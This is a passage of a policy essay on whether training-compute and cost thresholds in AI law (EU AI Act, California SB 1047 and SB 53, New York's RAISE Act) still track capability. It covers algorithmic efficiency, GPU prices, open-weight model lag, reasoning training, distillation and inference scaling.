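Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a is 10 when k is 0.3 but only about 3.2 when k is 0.6. The paper got anything from 1 to 50 times a year, depending on which of three model families it took k from. For models with the best recipes of their time, its central estimate was about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

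Prices provide a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. It estimates that algorithms account for about threefold a year, after limiting the data to open models, where competition keeps margins thin, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. These figures are for using models, and the cost of training them can fall at a different rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares other estimates with a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

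Ho's best guess, including post-training, is that a is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50, though he says this guess could easily change. A value of 3 is therefore little more than a cautious choice for an example.

There is also evidence for a slower rate, at least on some tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits fitted to earlier models still held well for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. A test with a maximum score can hide some progress, but the result makes it harder to justify one value of *a* for every ability. A threshold meant to catch models that can hack might have to fall at a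 quite different rate from one for models that can help with a pathogen.

### Who gets the efficiency gains

The gains may also depend on how much compute a developer starts with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs in small training experiments. Replacing the LSTM, the standard language model design before 2017, with the transformer, which nearly all current models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, the paper estimates a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

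If this is right, a developer with a small budget benefits much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, the paper estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress yields a gain of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would deliver through cheaper hardware. This makes it less likely that dangerous training will soon fit on a single consumer chip, the point at which *The Closing Window* (2026) expects compute-based governance to become infeasible. The two large gains, including the switch to the transformer, have also already happened and can't be repeated.

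Basing a law on this would be rash, however. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 extrapolates the curve by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better training data. Ho thinks data may account for much of the recent progress, partly because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data might help small developers as much as large ones.

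### What a dollar buys

Hardware has improved more slowly and more predictably. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, which correspond to p of about 1.3 and 1.4.

A newer analysis by Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100 generation. The measure adjusts for numerical precision, so a chip isn't rated higher for running twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The EU's FLOP count makes no such adjustment, so a developer that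 moves to 8-bit training gets about twice as many FLOP that count under the EU's rules per dollar, in addition to the 49% annual growth.

These are purchase prices, but California's SB 1047 would have used rental prices, which rose in 2026. Demand for H100s held firm or strengthened in late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, although the industry had expected rents to drop considerably once Blackwell chips arrived. Early in 2026, contract prices for memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year before. By October several providers had raised their H100 list prices, reversing the declines of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026).

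The size of the increase depends on which price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Amazon's cloud service charged $6.88 an hour on demand. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed costs about $190 million at the lowest of these prices and $480 million at the highest. Both figures are above SB 1047's $100 million, so in 2026 its cost condition would have exempted hardly any runs of this size on H100s.

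Newer chips did not make computation cheaper to rent. In late November a B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about three and a half times the H100's transaction price, but the B200 is only a bit more than twice as fast at 16-bit training. The comparison is rough because the two prices come from different measures.

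The rise in rents may not last, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply. But a law that converts FLOP into dollars at market rents is affected by all of these swings, and p can be below 1 for a year or more. If the rent for the same chip goes from $2 to $2.74 in a year, p is 2/2.74, or 0.73.

### How far a threshold drifts

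Suppose a capability takes F FLOP to train today. After a year it takes F ÷ a, and after two years F ÷ a². After t years:

FLOP needed = F ÷ a^t

If that computation costs M dollars today, the cost falls for two reasons. Developers need fewer FLOP, and each dollar buys p^t times as many of them:

money needed = M ÷ (a × p)^t

For example, a capability might need 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. If a is 3, p is 1.4 and t is three years, the compute falls by a factor of 3³, or 27, to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The cost falls by a factor of 4.2³, or about 74, to about $1.35 million. A developer could then produce the same capability while staying far below both of SB 1047's thresholds.

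The next table keeps p at 1.4 and varies a across Ho's range.

| a | FLOP needed after three years | Cost after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $4.6 million | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.35 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^23 | $36,000 | 1 year |
| 50 | 8 × 10^20 | $290 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend the highest estimates over several years. Ho raises the same doubt about his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply that efficiency improved a millionfold between two designs that are not very different. The rates probably apply only over a year or two, and to models within a few orders of magnitude of the frontier.

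Even slow efficiency gains matter for existing laws. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train. If efficiency has since improved by a factor of more than about 1.75 a year, a developer could match the model today with compute below the threshold, and the EU's presumption would not apply.

A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger therefore has to fall each year, by a factor of a if it is set in FLOP and a × p if it is set in dollars. The dollar threshold has to fall faster than the FLOP threshold whenever p is above 1, but it could fall more slowly in a year like 2026, when rents went up. Even then, with a at 3 and p at 0.73, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 2.2.

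*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation in chips. If *a* is about 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. An inspector looking for dangerous training would then have to watch clusters a tenth the size, and there are many more of those.

### Too high and too low at once

A law aimed at the frontier has the opposite problem. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued until 2030, developers could train such models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than now.

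If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, a FLOP threshold that follows the frontier rises by the same factor. A dollar threshold rises by a factor of g ÷ p, because part of the growth comes from cheaper chips. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and $100 million and shows where each threshold should be after three years, again using illustrative values (g = 5, a = 3 and p = 1.4).

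| What the law aims at | FLOP threshold | Cost threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models as capable as those first covered | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.35 million |
| The largest training runs | 1.25 × 10^28 | $4.6 billion |
| Developers who can spend $100 million on a model | 2.7 × 10^26 | $100 million |

If the legislature leaves the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, it ends up 27 times too high to catch every model as dangerous as the original ones and 125 times too low to single out the frontier. Switching to a cost threshold doesn't solve this. A fixed cost threshold stays closer to the frontier than a FLOP threshold does, but moves further from the level needed to catch dangerous models. Those two levels end up 3,375 times apart in either unit, because p cancels out. A fixed threshold keeps its meaning only if the aim is to spare small developers, and then it has to be set in dollars.

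The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the most advanced models, which the AI Act's definition is meant to capture. The threshold is also probably too high to cover every new model that could match the leading models of 2024. Raising it would miss more of those models, while lowering it would cover more models that are far from the frontier.

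The frontier grows less regularly than the formula implies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. When g is close to 1, a threshold that tracks the frontier can stay where it is, but one that tracks danger has to keep falling, because efficiency improves whether or not anyone trains a larger model.

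### Effective compute

A legislature could try to build the drift into the metric. Effective compute multiplies the FLOP a developer uses by the efficiency gained since a reference date:

effective compute = training FLOP × a^t

Suppose a law covers models above 10^26 effective FLOP, with January 2024 as the reference date. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), a developer who trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2027 multiplies that figure by 27 to get 1.35 × 10^26 effective FLOP, so the law covers the model without an amendment.

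But someone has to estimate *a*. If it is 2, the same model comes to 4 × 10^25 and is exempt, but if it is 10, the model is fifty times over the threshold. Both values are well within the range of respectable estimates, so a company that disliked the official figure could easily find an expert to dispute it. The EU's guidelines, by comparison, require a raw FLOP count to be accurate only to within 30%.

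A single efficiency figure for the whole industry would also be wrong for most developers. Mertens and colleagues found more than fortyfold differences in compute efficiency between models from the same firm. A regulator could measure each developer's efficiency separately, but that requires a finished model and a benchmark, so the regulator might as well use the benchmark score directly. If efficiency gains grow with scale, as the LSTM experiments suggest, no single multiplier is correct even for one developer, because a method that cuts compute by a factor of 6 in a small run might cut it by a factor of thousands in a large one.

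Epoch AI notes that the definition partly fails for distilled models. Copying from a larger model lets a developer reach an existing capability with less compute, but doesn't let the developer reach a new one with the same compute. Multiplying the FLOP count by a distillation gain would therefore make a modest copy look like a frontier model.

Effective compute works better inside one company than in law, as in Anthropic's 2024 policy of retesting after a fourfold increase. The company knows its own methods and compares each model with the one before, and an error only means it tests somewhat too early or too late. A legal threshold has to treat competitors alike and survive a court challenge, so lawmakers can probably use effective compute only for the direction and rough size of the correction.

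### How soon other developers catch up

The formulas suggest that a capability spreads quickly once someone produces it. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can test them and see when they were released.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has been similar for some time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

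Other measures give somewhat longer lags. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own capability index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Some developers of open models have probably trained on the public questions, or very similar ones, so the shorter figures may understate the lag.

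For a law about dangerous abilities, hacking is more relevant than general scores. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, where the closed frontier had been six to seven months before. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, just below GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which both date from April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own evaluations and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

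A model half a year behind the frontier can still do harm. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

None of this shows directly that later models use less compute, because a rich company can catch up by spending as much as the leader did. If a is 3 and p is 1.4, matching a frontier model six and a half months later still costs about 46% of the original price, which Amazon can easily afford but most startups cannot. So the short lag between the leaders and the best open models is poor evidence that small developers can now build dangerous models themselves, although they can download and modify them.

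Testing how a FLOP threshold drifts requires comparing models' training compute, and there are few good comparisons. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model did substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam, which implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. That gap reflects differences between the two companies more than a month of progress, so it can't sensibly be converted to a yearly rate, but it shows how poorly training FLOP can rank two leading models by capability.

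Ergo, a current model, has 1.1 trillion parameters, but only 55 billion of them are active for any one token, and the 6-times formula uses the active ones. If Amazon had pre-trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the total would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold of 10^25. Reaching that threshold would take about 30 trillion tokens, and reaching California's 10^26 would take 300 trillion, nearly twenty times as much text as Meta used. Post-training could add a good deal of compute, so this estimate doesn't show that Ergo is below either threshold. But by Raschka's measure it matches Claude Fable 5, one of the models that the US government put under export controls in June 2026. It seems quite possible for a developer to reach that general level less than six months later with a pre-training run below 10^26 FLOP.

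### Do the leaders meet new dangers first?

There is a good argument that a fixed or even a rising threshold can still protect the public, because better algorithms help the leaders too. With a at 3 and g at 5, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, while that of a developer with a constant FLOP budget grows only threefold. The leaders should therefore be the first to produce any new ability that depends on compute. If the law covers them, officials learn about the ability's dangers from a few large companies that can afford to test for them, before anyone else can reproduce the ability.

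The warning time depends on the follower's budget. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget needs about 1.6 years to reach the same capability if a is 3 and p is 1.4, and about ten months if a is 10. A developer with a hundredth of the budget needs twice as long. In hacking, defenders can use the warning time to have the strongest models find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

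Cybersecurity in 2026 fits the argument fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the new level of hacking ability first, the government noticed, and the best open models followed within months. But officials learned of the new ability from Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do, not from a FLOP threshold.

I'd be wrong to leave the argument there, because a warning helps only if someone can act on it in time.

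Four to seven months is enough to patch a known browser flaw but not to retrain hospital staff or replace a power grid's control systems. A legislature would usually need longer just to amend a threshold. Once a developer has released an open model, nobody can recall the copies.

Officials also have to know about the lead to use it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Officials get more warning than the public figures suggest if a company tells them about such a model, and less if it keeps the model to itself until release.

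The argument is weakest for abilities that don't depend mainly on general scale. A specialised biological model might become dangerous because it was trained on unusually good laboratory data, and its developer could be a small company that no frontier threshold covers. In that case the leading developers would not encounter the danger first, so monitoring them would give no warning.

When the leading developers are the first to build a model with a given ability, regulating them protects the public from that model but not from later models with the same ability. The developers of those later models have less money for safeguards and, if the threshold is still 10^26 FLOP, may have no duties at all.

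## Does training compute still indicate capability when models reason longer, are distilled or use tools?

Better pre-training algorithms make a FLOP threshold too high, and a legislature can respond by lowering it. The right response is less clear when a model gains capability from computation that the threshold undercounts or ignores. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress by training models to reason, letting them work longer on each answer, training small models on the output of large ones, and connecting models to tools.

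The computer scientist Sara Hooker anticipated some of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), which argued that the relationship between training compute and risk was too unstable to build a law on. Many techniques that greatly improve a model add nothing to its training FLOP, so they are, in her words, "completely ignored by compute thresholds" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). Two months after her paper, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length.

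### What reasoning training adds

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers mostly teach this through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons longest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. The writers thought o1's extra training had probably taken less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would barely have changed the scores.

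The 10% figure is a best guess, and it isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. o1-high also had more training and used more compute on each question, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives a better comparison. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

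According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until then used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of older-style post-training, while another pre-trains with 2 × 10^25 and uses 2 × 10^24 for reasoning training. On this estimate the two models perform about equally, but their totals are 2.02 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so California's SB 53 covers only the first. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough figure based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

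More reasoning training doesn't always bring such large gains. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, around 10^26 FLOP. This did not seem to improve the model much. A simple sum of FLOP therefore probably underweights the first round of reasoning training and may overweight later rounds.

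### How much compute post-training takes now

Researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind estimated in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it grows tenfold every four months, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute will match pre-training after eight months. Growth that fast has to stop soon afterwards, because continuing it would require multiplying the whole training budget.

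No public breakdown of training compute appears to exist for the leading companies' 2026 models, so the evidence comes from smaller or more open developers, and it varies widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models. Preference training and reinforcement learning for the larger reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the 1.12 million used for its base model. The same stages took only 7,000 GPU-hours for the version without long reasoning.

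Composer 2.5, a programming model that the software company Cursor released in May 2026, is at the other extreme. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of the total compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). If that total includes Moonshot's work, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the original. The EU treats a company that modifies a model as its provider at one-third of the original's compute, so Cursor would be far above that threshold.

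Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, its pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total for Composer 2.5 would be about 2 × 10^25. A law that counted only pre-training would put Composer 2.5 at less than a third of the EU's threshold, even though its total would be about twice the threshold.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, the information company, further trained the open model Qwen3.5 with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 44% of which went to reinforcement learning. The final run cost less than $450,000. The model's average benchmark score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but its programming score fell. Thomson Reuters selected the benchmarks, many of which concern law and tax.

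| Model | Compute for post-training or further training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-high (2024) | Under 10% of pre-training | Epoch AI's best guess |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | About 20% of pre-training | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About equal to pre-training | Reports cited by Ord |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | About 9% of the base model's GPU-hours | Developers' measurements |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% of the total | Handy AI |
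| Thomson-1.0-Large (2026) | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, base model not counted | Company's calculation |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their model is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but they count only their own FLOP. Most of the model's knowledge came from the pre-training of Qwen3.5, which they leave out. The company might still be a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. If it could not estimate the compute behind Qwen3.5, the EU's fallback limit for modifications would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the company used 14 times that.

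Experiments weakly suggest that reinforcement learning's share of the training budget will keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed budget to devote to reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. This evidence is weak because leading models are hundreds of times larger than either.

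### Teachers, students and synthetic data

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next in a text. In distillation, a small student model can also learn the probability that a larger teacher model assigned to each possible next token. This gives the student far more information per token, so it learns faster.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves differ partly because they compare different things. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Another project distilled a small model from Meta's Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the compute. A fairer comparison is with a model trained to the same performance without a teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which distillation used 60% less compute than that. They assume a saving of up to tenfold in the rules they propose.

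Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 10^24 to generate training data with it, and trains a student with 5 × 10^24. The EU's rules count only the data generation and the student's training, so the student's total is 6 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the company could keep the teacher off the EU market and sell only the student there. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model if it noticed the student's capabilities.

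Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A law could cover every model distilled from one above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. New York's legislature tried a version of the first in the original RAISE Act. But a very weak model can be distilled from a very strong one. A team of six trained a small model called Orca on answers from GPT-4, and covering every such project would bring in many of the developers that a threshold is meant to exempt. Chatbot output is also widespread on the web, so almost any new model has learned something from a large one. A workable rule would need a minimum amount of distillation and probably a test of the distilled model's capability.

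Synthetic data raises the same problem in a milder form. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers estimate that generating training text with GPT-4o for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which they called a relatively extreme case in 2025. The Olmo 3 figures suggest that such heavy use is less unusual now. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating synthetic data for the Olmo 3 family caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs.

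The EU counts most of this computation, but how much it improves a model depends on what the developer generates with it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a synthetic task in which an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it and pass the program's original tests. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for the previous model. A well-designed set of such tasks may improve a model far more per FLOP than a larger quantity of generated text, and total training FLOP doesn't distinguish between them.

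### Trading training for inference

A developer can also make a model more capable without further training by letting it compute for longer. Ord reports that the final version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had a rating of 3,055 when it played without searching ahead, about the level of a professional. With the same training FLOP, but searching through thousands of possible moves before each turn, it had a rating of 5,185, far above any human's.

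For language models, several researchers have tried to state an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

| Source | Increase in inference compute | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times, then little further gain |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and code | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
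| Ord | 10 times | 3 to 10 times, often levelling off after a few such steps |

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. At the rate Pistillo and Villalobos give for most tasks, the same increase would only make it match a model trained with about 10^26. Both rates draw on a 2023 Epoch AI study that Villalobos co-wrote and that predates models trained to reason. Pistillo and Villalobos add data from experiments in which a model produces many answers and keeps the best. In a coding test, making 1,000 times as many attempts improved results more than using 100 times as much training compute. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure how much training compute extra inference can replace.

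Producing many answers helps only if there is a way to pick out the right one. Software can test code automatically, and a hacker can see whether a break-in succeeded, but someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to check each suggestion. Extra inference is therefore likely to add more to the danger from hacking than from biology, and a single rate for converting inference compute into training compute would be wrong for at least one of them.

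Using more inference compute in place of training compute makes financial sense for someone with few questions, but not for someone with very many. A model with 50 billion parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^14 for an answer of a thousand tokens. Spending 10,000 times as much on an answer takes 10^18 FLOP. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed needs almost three hours for this, which costs about $6 at $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion at the same hourly price and 40% of peak speed. A criminal with a hundred hard questions would pay less than $600, but a company answering a billion ordinary ones would pay more than $5 billion, so it would do better to train a larger model.

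### Tools and the software around a model

With a web browser, a place to run code and a file for notes, a model can do things it can't do in a plain conversation. Researchers from Epoch AI and DeepMind found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, though its training compute was the same.

The software that models run in can change which of two models scores higher. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes an index of programming ability on which Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's own software. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's Claude Code at its highest reasoning setting, but scored lower than Composer 2.5 in Cursor's software.

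Tools also create a legal problem, because the company that adds them is often not the one that trained the model, and it may add them a year after release. Some systems have no single total for training compute. Harned describes one that passed questions among six open models and beat GPT-4o on a benchmark of chatbot answers. The EU's guidelines add up the compute when a company merges several models' parameters into one model, but these six stay separate.

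### What Ord expects to change

Ord thinks the consequences depend on how the extra inference is used. If it is used to serve users, a new model has less immediate effect, because a company whose model needs 100 times more inference can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems that match human experts might cost more than the experts, which would give governments time to study them. Stealing a model's parameters would be less worthwhile for a thief who wanted to sell the service, who would still have to pay for the chips. The stolen parameters would be just as useful to someone who wanted help with a single weapon, and more models would be good enough for that purpose.

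This scenario weakens compute thresholds most, because capability rises without any training that would count towards the threshold. Inference can also run in many smaller data centres, so it is harder for a government to identify who has a very capable system by monitoring the largest ones.

In Ord's other scenario, companies use inference during training. A model works on a problem for a long time, and the company trains the next version to give the same answer quickly. Then it repeats the process, which is how AlphaGo Zero learned. The EU would count this computation, but Ord points out that the EU's duties apply when a company puts the model on the market, so a company could improve a model many times internally before anyone outside knew. Ord thinks this strengthens the case for regulating companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

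Epoch AI doubts that heavy inference costs would hold AI back for long, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. If Epoch is right, the delay that Ord hopes for may be short. Developments since he wrote fit his second scenario at least as well as his first. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating the attempts took 87% of the energy used for post-training. When developers use reinforcement learning on the scale of Composer 2.5, the training total includes much of the missing compute.

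### Do the best models still need the most compute?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that reasoning and tools don't make a weak model strong. Good evidence suggests that the base model matters. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* says that the better Cursor's model predicted text after pre-training, the better it performed after reinforcement learning. Ord makes a similar point about inference, noting that a large model can think for longer too. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

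The best model isn't necessarily the one with the largest base model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its flagship models improved for 18 months through post-training alone. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

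### Can a law count what is missing?

Post-training is the easiest gap to close, and both the EU and California already include it. It is harder to measure than pre-training because chips sit idle for much of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues estimate that chips ran at 56% of peak speed, give or take 19 points, in the longer of their two reinforcement-learning stages. That uncertainty is about a third of the estimate, which alone exceeds the 30% margin the EU allows.

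Inference compute is harder to include. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any unusually large amount into its training equivalent and add it to the total. Their example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request but instead uses 10^15. They count this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and equate it to two orders of magnitude of training compute, so they would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. The baseline is a bigger problem, because a model of that size uses 10^11 FLOP for about one token. Taken literally, the rule would treat any 10,000-token answer as an unusually large use of inference, yet Olmo 3's reasoning model averaged more tokens than that per attempt during training.

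Even with a better baseline, the developer of an open model doesn't control how long its users run it, so the model's total would rise after release if someone gave it a bigger compute budget.

Ord mentions a simpler option of keeping the 10^26 FLOP threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. This distinction made sense when few models could reason. Now that reasoning training is routine, the lower threshold would apply to most new general-purpose models, in effect cutting the threshold a hundredfold.

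Governments could instead monitor inference through the companies that sell it. *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state running the model itself, and they would largely miss people who run open models on their own hardware. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

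### How crude can a filter be?

Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer defended training compute in 2024 as a first filter that need not predict capability exactly, but it accepted that o1 might weaken the link between compute and capability. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or adding a clause for models that perform as well as those above the threshold, and admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

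The defence works well if the filter is meant to find frontier companies. They spend the most on pre-training, reasoning and inference combined, and a threefold error in one model's total hardly matters.

Training compute works less well as a filter if the filter is meant to catch every dangerous model. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements, but reasoning training could use up that whole margin. If a danger first appears in ordinary models at 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold saving from reasoning training lowers that to 10^25, and a further hundredfold gain from inference would lower it to 10^23. The true figure is probably higher because the two savings overlap: reasoning models do well partly because they think for longer. But Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 at the end of 2024, so a threshold that low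 would leave regulators with most of the work the filter was supposed to spare them.

### What happens to a cost threshold

A cost threshold gives reinforcement learning more weight than a FLOP threshold does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range and $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million in pre-training and $44 million in reinforcement learning. Since early reasoning training also adds more capability per FLOP, cost may indicate capability better than FLOP here, but the match is coincidental because the extra cost comes from less efficient use of chips. A company whose software kept its chips busier would lower its cost without making its model less capable.

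New York's original cost test counted only the final training run, but most of the money goes to other work. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3, and more than 91% in every post-training stage. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million developing its models, roughly 90 times the cost of the larger model's final run. A company that has paid for the experiments can reuse the resulting recipe very cheaply, so a test based on annual research spending would reflect the experimental work much better than one based on a single run.

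Training-cost tests do not include inference, because users pay for it after the model is trained. A revenue test captures some inference spending, since a company that charges for long reasoning earns more as its customers use more of it.

### A capability test needs a budget

Testing the finished model avoids having to decide which training to count, but the tester must decide how much computation the model may use on each task. On Cursor's own programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% at its default setting and 64.8% at its highest, while GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% and 64.3%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, above both models at their default settings and below both at their highest. If a law covered any model that scored above 63.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would be covered only if they were tested at the higher setting.

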